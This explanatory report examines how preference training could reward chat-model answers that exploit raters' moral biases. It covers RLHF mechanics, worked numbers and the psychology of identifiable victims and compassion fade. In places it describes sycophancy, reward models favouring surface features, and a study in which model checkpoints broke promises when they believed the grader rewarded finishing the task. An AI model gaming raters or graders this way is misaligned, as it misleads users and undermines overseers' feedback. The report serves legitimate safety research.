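# How AI models could exploit biased moral intuitions to win rater approval

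## What rater approval is, and which moral intuitions count as biased

Rater approval is the score or preference a rater gives to an AI model's answer. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, and is often another AI model used in place of a person. The companies that build chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude use these ratings to train a model to write more answers of the kind raters liked and fewer of the kind they disliked.

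Rater approval is a stand-in for quality, and sometimes a poor one. People's moral judgments can shift for reasons they would reject on reflection. For example, one child with a name and a face may draw more concern than thousands reported only as a number. If these biases affect ratings, a model can win approval by appealing to them without giving a better answer. An exploit here means a feature of an answer that raises its rating without improving it, whether or not the model intends this.

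### How preference training works

Suppose a user has $10,000 to give away and asks a chat model whether to spend it on one named child's operation or on malaria nets expected to save two children (the figures are illustrative). The model writes two answers. The first compares what the money buys in each case, how certain each result is, and how many children are likely to live. The second tells the named child's story and omits the numbers. A rater reads both answers and picks one.

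Preference training means training a model to produce answers that raters prefer. It comes after the developer has trained the model on a large amount of text and on examples of good answers. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a large collection of raters' choices between answers. Each choice gives the developer little information. Some rating screens let raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce this to which answer was preferred before training. The chosen answer may also be bad, because the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative.

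A second model, called the reward model, then learns to predict the picks by giving each answer to a question a single numerical score. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, developers commonly assume a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. With a one-point gap, the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance, and with a three-point gap, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predicted chances fit the raters' picks, without taking the raters' reasons into account.

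In the last step, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithms also keep the model close to its starting point, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026). The same review describes a shortcut, direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model on the picks without a separate reward model.

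Human annotators take part at the comparison stage. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, working from long, detailed instructions. Even so, he writes, some biases in the data reflect human habits that a developer would often not think to mention to annotators. One of his examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

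Users act as raters when they click thumbs-up under an answer or choose between two answers on the same screen. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a separate reward signal. Other signals covered matters such as correctness and safety. After training, users' approval also helps OpenAI decide whether to release a model. OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use it.

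AI judges, which are language models prompted to score or compare answers, replace people at the comparison stage. Human data is expensive, and Lambert says many teams new to the method use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

Developers can build preference pairs automatically when a program can check the response, such as the answer to a math problem or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. But no program can check whether the $10,000 should go to the operation or the nets. Training on questions like that has to rely on someone's judgment, so the habits behind that judgment matter more.

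### Four biases

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help or concern to one described individual than to a statistical group in equal need. For example, office workers may raise the money for a colleague's daughter's surgery in an afternoon but ignore a poster asking for the same sum for the children's ward.

Scope insensitivity means that people's judgments of value barely change when the number affected changes greatly. For example, someone might give $30 to an appeal for one flooded village, and would have given the same amount for forty.

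A framing effect occurs when people judge the same facts differently because the wording has changed. For example, a patient agrees to an operation when told that nine in ten people survive it, but hesitates when told that one in ten die.

Moral licensing is judging a doubtful act, your own or someone else's, more leniently because of earlier good conduct. For example, a man who volunteered at a food bank on Saturday forgives himself for padding his expense claim on Monday, and his manager, who knows he volunteered, forgives him too.

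### A test for bias

As a working test, this report counts a judgment as biased when it depends on a feature that the rater would say should not matter after seeing both versions with the same facts. The test uses the rater's own standards because none of these tendencies is a mistake by definition. Treating the nets as the right answer and every other answer as biased would assume one moral theory.

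The patient is an easy case because, shown the two sentences together, he is unlikely to insist that a 90% survival rate is better news than a 10% death rate. The manager is a harder case because the answer depends on what he is judging. A good record is some evidence that the padded claim was an honest slip, so he can stand by his leniency as a judgment about what the man intended. But the food bank has no bearing on whether padding a claim is acceptable, and he would probably admit that. Scope insensitivity fits the test less neatly because the bias is a failure to adjust a judgment when the numbers change. The rater has to see both numbers before he can disown having ignored the difference.

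The test has weaknesses. A rater may disown a preference out of embarrassment or defend it out of stubbornness. Two raters can give the same verdict for the same reason, yet only one counts as biased, because only that one objects to being swayed by it. The test also demands more evidence than an experiment showing that judgments shifted between two versions, because that result leaves open whether the participants would call the shift an error.

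We can test the rater who picked the story over the comparison by showing her both answers again, with the figures in each. She may say that the second child should have counted and that she never thought about him. She would then be rejecting her own pick, and leaving out the numbers was an exploit. Or she may say that she would still pay for the operation. Her moral view then passes the test, but her pick is still open to question, because her job was to rate answers, not to choose a charity. She can favor the operation and still agree that a reply to this user ought to mention that the nets would be expected to save two children.

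### The dispute over the test

Some philosophers think that priority for identified people is often correct, which would make "bias" the wrong word for it. Stefánsson (2024), in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, describes a trapped miner who will die unless his employer pays for a rescue. The same money would cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point, saving almost one life in expectation. Many people would rescue the trapped man. Stefánsson argues that they have a good reason, because a gain in someone's chance of survival matters more morally the lower that chance was to begin with, just as a pair of shoes is worth much more to a person who has none than to a person who has three. The rescue takes the trapped miner from almost no chance to a very good one, while the other miners would go from a good chance to a slightly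 better one.

The argument can apply to the $10,000 question. Suppose the nets protect 1,000 children, each with a 95% chance of surviving the next few years, and raise each chance by 0.2 percentage points, which saves two lives on average. Suppose also that the named child will certainly die without the operation and certainly live with it. If the moral value of a survival chance is its square root (an arbitrary curve that flattens as chances rise), the operation is worth 1 and the nets about 1.03, which is nearly the same. With a cube root, which flattens faster, the nets are worth about 0.69, so the operation is worth more. A rater who knows every number could therefore choose to save one child over two without making a reasoning error.

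This is a limited defense. On Stefánsson's account, the child has priority because her risk is so high, and a child with the same prognosis whose name and story we didn't know would have the same claim. He also rejects any view on which one trapped miner would outweigh an expected million lives, and he holds that the case for identified people is weaker in countries where everyone's risk of death is high, which is where many malaria nets go. Applying these limits requires the figures that the story answer omits. Stefánsson also grants that when people favor identified victims, they may often do so because of faulty statistical reasoning.

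Other defenders of the distinction between identified people and others set different limits on it. By Stefánsson's account, Norman Daniels lets the concentration of risk on one person only break ties. Johann Frick compares claims one person at a time, so many small claims can't add up to outweigh a large one, but he allows separate reasons for saving more lives to override the result. James (2013), in *When Helping the Victim Matters More Than Helping a Victim*, also argues that the distinction has good moral grounds. Michael Slote comes closest to defending the pull of the story itself, because he thinks the natural direction of human empathy justifies spending more on identified people. Stefánsson replies that some unlucky people arouse nobody's empathy, and it is hard to see how their lives could then count equally. The reply looks strong, but a rater who sided with Slote after seeing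 all the facts would not disown her judgment, so she would not be biased by the test's standard.

Philosophers on the other side hold that only the expected number of lives saved should count. Much of the disagreement is about whether it matters how risk is spread among people, apart from how many die. A skeptic can say that a better chance of living is worth nothing to someone who dies anyway. Stefánsson thinks a chance can be good for a person even if the hoped-for outcome never happens, though he says his argument does not depend on this claim.

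Economists also disagree about what scope insensitivity shows in contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as the protection of a wilderness. Critics think that if answers barely change with the amount protected, the surveys measure nothing real. Defenders reply that such answers can be reasonable. In an example from *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, one group hears that a purchase of habitat will protect five endangered species, and another hears that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that saving the habitat saves all five anyway, and so value the same outcome as the first group. Rollins and Lyke (1998), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, studied remote wilderness parks and argued that each further park may be worth less to people than the last. If people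 already have plenty of parks, a survey would then find that their answers barely change as more are added, even if everyone answered sensibly. The OECD describes the method as still controversial after thousands of studies, and reports that the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012.

Diminishing value explains judgments about parks better than judgments about children, since few raters would say that a second child's life is worth less because the first child is already safe. The point about what people think they are pricing carries over more easily. A rater who gives the same mark to answers about 200 deaths and 20,000 deaths may be marking the clarity of the writing, which need not improve as the death toll rises.

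Whether a model is exploiting a bias is debatable when a rater knowingly prioritizes a person in immediate danger, or has a sensible reason to place similar value on outcomes of different sizes. It is much less debatable when wording alone changed the rater's judgment, or when an answer left out a number the rater would have wanted.

### When emotion informs

A third answer to the $10,000 question could tell the child's story and put the figures beside it. The story can show what the illness is like and what the operation would change, which a count of lives saved does not convey. A reader who knows malaria only as a rate per thousand may also need a description of a sick child to understand what the nets prevent. A rater therefore has good reason to prefer this answer to a bare table.

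Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, draws a similar line. It permits appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant", but rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases, and false impressions created by selective emphasis. It also counts an attempt at influence as a warning sign if the person would be upset to learn about it. This is close to the test of disowning, except that the model has to predict the person's reaction before it answers.

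Choosing what to emphasize is not always manipulation. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks Claude whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not claim that nothing would have helped, but it may point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time. The owner has no decision left that depends on what Claude leaves out, but the user with $10,000 does. An answer that gives her only numbers can also leave out something she needs. For instance, it might compare two expected lives saved with one without explaining that the two is an average, while the operation's result is close to certain.

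## Why training on approval would reward appeals to biased intuition

We can write a rater's score for an answer as the sum of three parts:

r = quality + bias bonus + noise

Quality is how good the answer is by the standards the rater would endorse after seeing all the facts. The bias bonus is the approval the answer gains from a feature that the rater would say should not count. Noise is chance variation between ratings, caused by things like a misread sentence or a hurried click.

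Here is the $10,000 question again, with made-up numbers. The comparison answer has a quality of 1.0 and no bonus. The story answer has a quality of only 0.5 because it leaves out the figures, but naming a child adds a bonus of 0.8. Without noise, the story answer scores 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the better comparison answer.

### Why more raters do not help

If raters' random errors are independent, averaging 100 ratings cuts the typical random error to a tenth, but the bonus stays at 0.8 because every rater who shares the bias adds the same 0.8.

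Pooling people's judgments works well for correcting individual mistakes. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people evaluated AI systems' work on software development tasks, where small but serious bugs are easy to overlook. They then discussed the evidence and agreed on a verdict. Judged against that verdict, one person was wrong on about 24% of the judgments of one system, while a majority vote of the three was wrong on around 5%. The vote was more accurate because the three mostly missed different things.

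Raters who share a bias will agree with each other, so checking for disagreement will not catch it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions, which can push a whole group of annotators in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two preference datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions, so it may not be harmless noise. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They say such problems are common in judgments about values.

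### From raters' picks to a trained model

As a formula, the Bradley–Terry model is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. The scores rA and rB are each answer's quality plus its bonus, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Noise has no separate term, but it is why the formula gives a probability instead of a certainty. When the story answer scores 0.3 higher, it wins 57% of comparisons, compared with 38% without the bonus.

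Adding raters makes the wrong result more likely. If 101 raters all share the bonus and otherwise err independently, a majority picks the story answer about 93% of the time. Without the bonus, a majority would pick the comparison answer more than 99% of the time.

A reward model that fits these picks perfectly will learn the same gap of 0.3. The next step trains the chat model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution to this problem, which in simplified notation is:

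π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer, π₀(y) is the chance that the model would have written it before this training, and π(y) is the chance afterwards. The reward for the answer is r(y). β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets training change the model more. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the chances are rescaled to add up to 1.

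Suppose the model can write only our two answers and starts by writing the story answer 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default in their own method. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by 0.1 gives 3, so training multiplies the odds by exp(3), or about 20, making them about 20 to 9. The story answer now makes up about 69% of outputs, even though its lead among raters was modest. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summarizing forum posts, the share would reach only 17%.

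The effect also depends on how often the model wrote the story answer before training. If it did so once in a thousand times, the same training would raise that share to about 2%. Training cannot make an answer more common if the model never writes it.

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chat model write several answers and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. If each of ten drafts has a 10% chance of telling the story, at least one will tell it about 65% of the time, and a draft that does will score highest.

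*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result for models that can write many different answers. Under the ideal solution, a feature becomes more common exactly when answers that have it average a higher value of exp(r/β) than answers that lack it. Because exp grows so fast, a few answers with extremely high rewards can determine whether the feature becomes more common. When training is light, only the average rewards matter. Even then, a feature can become less common although answers with it win most comparisons, because a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins.

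One experiment tested this theory on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the replies that agreed with the error scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many drafts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism, but the experiment covered only agreement with factual errors, so it doesn't show that replies appealing to moral biases also score higher.

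Both formulas are idealizations. In practice, reward models learn from limited data, and training does not reach the ideal solution. The percentages here therefore show the direction and rough strength of the pressure but do not predict how any actual model will behave.

### How large a bias has to be

A small bias matters mainly when the two answers are close in quality. With a bonus of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the story answer's share still rises from 10% to about 23% if the answers are equally good. If the comparison answer keeps its lead of 0.5 in quality, the story answer's share falls to about 0.2%, even though raters would still pick it in 40% of comparisons.

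Near-ties may be common, however, because two drafts from the same model are often similar in quality. A rater who doesn't notice that the figures are missing will also see no gap in quality to offset the bonus.

Psychologists usually report the size of a bias as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. We can convert d into the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) give the formula as Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose one group of raters sees an answer with a named victim and another sees the same answer without one. If d = 0.10, a random rater from the first group gives a higher score than a random rater from the second 53% of the time.

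The table shows each step of the calculation for three effect sizes. The calculation treats the chance of a higher score as the chance of winning a comparison between equally good answers. The last two columns give the story answer's share of outputs after training, starting from 10% with β = 0.1.

| Effect size (d) | Chance of a higher score | Matching bonus | Share if quality is equal | Share if the other answer is better by 0.5 |
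|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 53% | 0.11 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 0.22 | 56% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.9% |
| 1.56 | 87% | 1.86 | over 99% | over 99% |

By the usual benchmarks, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and points out that a small effect can matter a great deal, as when a program with d = 0.1 reliably reduces suicides. The label "small" can also mislead in preference training, where a d of 0.22 is enough to make the story answer the more common of two equally good answers.

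The conversion is rough. It assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and Perugini and colleagues found in simulations that it can be very inaccurate when they don't. Charitable donations, a common measure in this field, are often far from a bell curve because many people give nothing and a few give a lot. The conversion also compares two people who each saw one version, whereas in preference training one rater usually sees both answers, which may make the bias weaker or stronger.

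### Three routes to exploiting a bias

The formula predicts how often the trained model will write the story answer, but not the internal process that produces it. At least three different processes could produce the same 69% rate, and they would lead to different behavior once the raters or the questions changed.

One route doesn't require the model to understand why these appeals work, or even to represent raters at all. If answers with a named child happen to score well, training strengthens whatever produced them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever it sees some, simply because grabbing trash earned reward in the past. The sign of this route would be a model that keeps adding names and ages even after learning that its current readers dislike them, and that doesn't start exploiting other biases that training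 never rewarded.

Reward models can give a feature extra reward even where people have no bias toward it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of this kind had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. A chat model trained on such a reward would pick up features that the human raters slightly disliked, so skill at reading people would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

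Appeals to biased intuition could also come from a general habit of pleasing raters. A model that had learned to agree with users and praise their work might extend the habit to moral questions and tell users the moving story they seem to want. Researchers could test this by checking whether training that rewards only flattery also increases appeals to identifiable victims, and whether training against either behavior reduces the other.

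Studies of models' internal workings are some evidence against a single habit of this sort. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that unwarranted agreement and unwarranted praise correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken either one without affecting the other. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that different kinds of social pressure work through different internal pathways. Flattery and appeals to status triggered sycophancy most strongly, while recasting the request in moral terms consistently reduced it. Neither result rules the habit out, since training that rewarded several behaviors at once could strengthen them all even if their internal pathways were separate.

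In the last route, the AI model deliberately chooses its answer based on what it believes the rater is likely to reward. Its written reasoning may show this, but a model can act on such beliefs without writing them down. A better test is to change what the model believes about the rater, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The two had to differ because a model trained only on documents about the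 grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

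So at least one model came to depend heavily on its beliefs about the grader, and more so as training went on. The result comes from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may reason about graders in those tasks but rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. A similar test for moral bias would give one copy of a model documents saying that graders favor named victims and users favor helping more people, and give another copy documents saying the reverse. If each copy's advice on the $10,000 matched what its graders favored, the model would be using its beliefs about the rater.

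The routes call for different remedies. If the model has only a rigid habit, removing the bonus for named victims should remove the behavior. But a model that reasons about its raters could switch to another bias that the developer has not corrected. *The behavioral selection model* argues that varied training favors such general strategies because a narrow habit doesn't help in a new situation. It also argues that a collection of narrow habits may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

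### Why choices alone cannot separate values from biases

The worked example assumed that the story answer's 1.3 consists of 0.5 for quality and 0.8 for bias. Raters' picks cannot confirm that split, because a quality of 1.3 with no bias would produce the same 57%, as would a quality of 2.0 with a bias of 0.7 against stories. Collecting more picks would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the split.

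Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. An observer sees only the actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the person's wants and always produce the observed behavior.

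Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior can lead to an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they show that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and acts mechanically. Others are that the person is perfectly rational and always wants exactly what they do, or that they want the reverse and always fail. Each takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behavior. A believable explanation takes more because it has to include how strong each bias is in each setting. For example, an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

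The simplicity argument is less secure than the basic proof. It depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that believable accounts are always longer is a conjecture. The paper also says there is "no reason for despair", since a few assumptions about what people want and how they err might let an observer work out the rest from enough data. It calls these assumptions normative because they can't be learned from observation alone.

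Asking raters whether they would reject their own choice on reflection relies on the assumption that their considered judgment counts for more than their first one. This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. This is a bigger worry for identifiable victims, where considered views differ, than for framing effects.

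### Google DeepMind's account of rater bias

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) briefly discuss biased ratings in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They write that psychological biases probably affect raters' choices and make it harder for a reward model to learn what people truly value. In their main example, raters may choose longer answers because these tend to be more informative, and the reward model then learns to reward length itself. Raters may also simply like long answers, or use length as a shortcut when tired or careless, which strengthens the pattern the reward model learns.

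The paper lists other biases that could matter, including a preference for whatever comes first or last, a tendency to agree, and egocentric bias, which may lead raters to favor answers that match their own views. The list includes none of the four moral biases, though the paper describes it as incomplete and predicts that new biases will become relevant as rating gets harder. The argument draws on general psychology and known faults in reward models, not on experiments with moral questions.

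Google DeepMind's broader plan is to use AI to help break questions that are too hard for people into easier ones they can judge. But the paper concedes that people "may be systematically biased even for fairly simple questions". On the $10,000 question, for example, a rater with all the figures in front of her might still favor the named child.

Shah and colleagues suggest either avoiding situations where bias is extreme or correcting for it by "inverting" a model of human behavior. Inverting the model means working backward from a rater's choice to the judgment she would have made without the bias. A more ambitious version would learn the model of bias from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result limits how much the data can help. Before subtracting 0.8 from the score of every answer that names a child, a developer would have to decide that the name should not have affected the score.

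## Experiments on people: one named victim against many

Psychologists usually measure the identifiable victim effect with charity appeals. They show one group an appeal about a named person and another group an appeal about many people, then compare how much the groups give. The most famous of these experiments found large differences, but bigger studies since then have mostly found little or no difference. The evidence for scope insensitivity has held up better, although the results depend on how researchers ask the question.

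### Rokia and the millions

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran four experiments around a university in Pennsylvania. In the first, 121 people each earned five one-dollar bills for completing a survey about technology. They then read a letter asking them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. One version showed a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing severe hunger, and said any donation would go to her. The other listed figures on hunger, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. People returned their donations in a sealed envelope.

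Half of the participants first read a short lesson about the effect. It explained that people typically react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and drew over $700,000 in donations. The average gifts were:

| Appeal | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, people gave Rokia more than twice as much as they gave the statistical victims. The lesson narrowed this gap by cutting giving to Rokia by about half. It did not significantly change giving to the statistical victims.

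Participants may have taken the statement that people react "more" to specific victims as a hint that people give too much. To check, the researchers gave another 99 people either that lesson or one saying that people react less strongly to statistics. Average gifts were low with both lessons, between $1.00 and $1.43 in each group.

Participants in the remaining experiments were not given a lesson. In one, 159 people read about Rokia, the statistics or both. Those who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, those who read only the statistics gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story therefore removed most of its advantage over the statistics alone. In the last experiment, 165 people either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings before reading an appeal. Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who had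 described their feelings, but the task made no significant difference to gifts for statistical victims.

Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating any for the many. For a charity, teaching donors about the bias backfired because total giving fell. The same lesson might help a developer who wants to reduce the bias bonus, because it shrank the gap between the two appeals from $1.66 to $0.10. But raters who have learned to distrust sympathy might also mark down an answer whose story tells the user something useful.

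### One sick child or eight

A named child differs from a statistic both in being identified and in being alone. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated the two. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University what they would give toward a drug for one dying child or for eight. The drug cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in either case, so the group appeal offered eight lives for the price of one. The appeals also differed in how much they disclosed about the children. Average pledges, in shekels, were:

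| What the appeal disclosed | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the eight children made no significant difference to pledges. A single identified child drew significantly higher pledges than a single unidentified one only when the appeal included a photograph. Pledges to a child with a name but no photograph were higher on average, but they varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. That condition is the closest to a typical chat model's answer, which is only text.

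In a third experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. Donations averaged 6.37 shekels for a single identified child and 3.22 for the identified group. Psychologists call this preference for one victim over several the singularity effect. Kogut and Ritov link it to distress. Participants reported more distress over the single child, but their ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ.

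### The later record

Neither classic result has held up when repeated. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia work, by Maier, Wong and Feldman, and records it as failed. Whether people read about an identified victim or statistics explained essentially none of the variation in what they gave, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only about 0.3%. Because the study found no identified-victim effect for teaching to remove, it could not confirm that teaching people about the effect backfires.

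Another entry in the atlas, FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, covers the work on sick children and records a failed replication by Majumder and colleagues in 2024. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and analyzed answers from 1,835. Participants imagined having $5 to give to one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details significantly changed how much people offered. They did offer less to children described as Russian than to children described as American, with a d of about 0.24. Pledges averaged around $3, but many people offered the full $5, so the cap may have hidden some differences.

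*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the two letters in the Rokia experiment differed in more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help. The other letter listed facts in bullet points, with no picture and no explanation of what a donation would do. Hart and colleagues removed these differences in an experiment with 1,085 people. One text described Rokia, and the other replaced her name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each text appeared with a child's photograph, with a map or with no image. Participants could pledge part of a $50 prize they might win. The two texts produced no significant difference in pledges, feelings, support for government aid or willingness to volunteer. An earlier experiment with 924 people, about mothers living in poverty,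 had also found no difference between one victim and many.

The same confusion could arise with AI answers. A rater might prefer an answer that tells a story because it explains what the money would do, and that preference would not be a sign of bias.

Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping, or a d of about 0.10. The classic experiments implied far larger effects, with a d of roughly 0.9 for Rokia versus the statistics and 0.7 for one child versus eight with real money. The three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

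Even .05 may be too high. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it measures a large effect, so if journals prefer significant results, the average published effect will be larger than the true effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalyzed the same studies with a method that accounts for this. It fits several statistical models, which differ in whether they include a real effect and whether they include selective publication, and gives more weight to those that predict the data better. The combined estimate was r = .002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

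In the previous section's calculation, an effect size of d = 0.10 raised the story answer's share from 10% to 26% when the two answers were equally good. With r = .002, d is about 0.004, and the share rises to only about 10.4%.

*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a wider review of research on giving, led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam, that had similar results. The review found that about 60% of replications agreed with the original study. The identifiable victim effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

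### Money, pictures and mood

The effect could still be real in some circumstances even if it averages near zero. For example, people might respond to a named child only when they can actually help, and both failed replications used imaginary money. But Kogut and Ritov found the effect with both imaginary and real money, and the failures in field experiments also count against this explanation.

Vividness is another possible cause of the effect, since Kogut and Ritov's result depended on a photograph. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) examined four possible causes in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* and, according to Kogut and Ritov, found that vivid details about a victim made no difference. Kogut and Ritov suggest that this was because each participant considered several victims and so may have thought of them as a group. This does not explain Hart and colleagues' experiment, in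 which each person read one appeal and a child's photograph still had no effect.

Some evidence suggests that mood affects whether people give more to an identified victim. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, showed 197 students sad, neutral or cheerful videos and then asked for real donations to sick children. After sad videos, students gave an average of 5.06 shekels to an identified child and 2.86 to children in general. After neutral videos, they gave 4.72 and 2.70. After cheerful videos, they gave more to children in general (5.64) than to an identified child (4.44). Sabato and Kogut think happy people avoid a sad story that might spoil their mood. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference among the three moods was not statistically significant (p = .08). It became significant (p = .025) only when the researchers combined the sad and neutral groups,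 as their hypothesis suggested.

If mood does matter, the bias of a model's raters would change from day to day. An annotator who has spent the morning reading about illness might favor the named child more than a user who has just asked for party ideas.

### Compassion fade

Compassion fade is a decline in feeling and help as the number of people in need rises. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the decline starts when a second person is added. Swedish students read about one child, Rokia or Moussa, or about both. With imaginary money, they offered an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to the pair. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that is significant at the usual level only on a one-sided test.

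In another experiment, 107 students each decided how much to give to one child, to two children and to eight, while sensors recorded activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling. Each student knew that one decision, picked at random, would determine a real gift. The average gift was 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Muscle activity, which the researchers treated as a sign of positive feeling, also fell as the number of children rose.

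The total given fell by only about 14%, from 24.9 kronor for one child to 21.3 for eight, but the amount per child fell by 89%, from 24.9 kronor to 2.7. Even if a replication found no drop in the total, people would still be almost ignoring the number of children. For anyone who wants judgments to reflect how many people benefit, the failure of donations to rise with the number of children is therefore a bigger problem than the drop in the total.

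Presenting the children as a family eliminated the decline. Another 131 students offered an average of 31.8 kronor to a single child, 20.0 to eight unrelated children and 32.1 to the same eight described as a family in one photograph. Each version had only about 26 students, and the money was imaginary. The result suggests that an answer could change how much people care about a group by presenting it differently. The decline may also depend on what people already care about. For environmental causes, *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found a decline only among people who were not environmentalists.

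Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two emergency plans for a train leaking toxic gas, a task closer to judging advice than donating is. Plan A had equal chances of killing 60 or 40 people, and plan B had equal chances of killing 150 people or nobody. Plan B would kill more people on average (75, compared with 50 for plan A), but close to half of the students chose it. When plan B's better outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one engineer, who was named and shown in a photograph, support for the plan fell to 34%.

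Here, more people chose the plan with fewer expected deaths when the victim was named. But that version also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had given as their reason for choosing plan B. No version had one unnamed death, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of naming the engineer from the effect of removing that chance.

### Scope insensitivity

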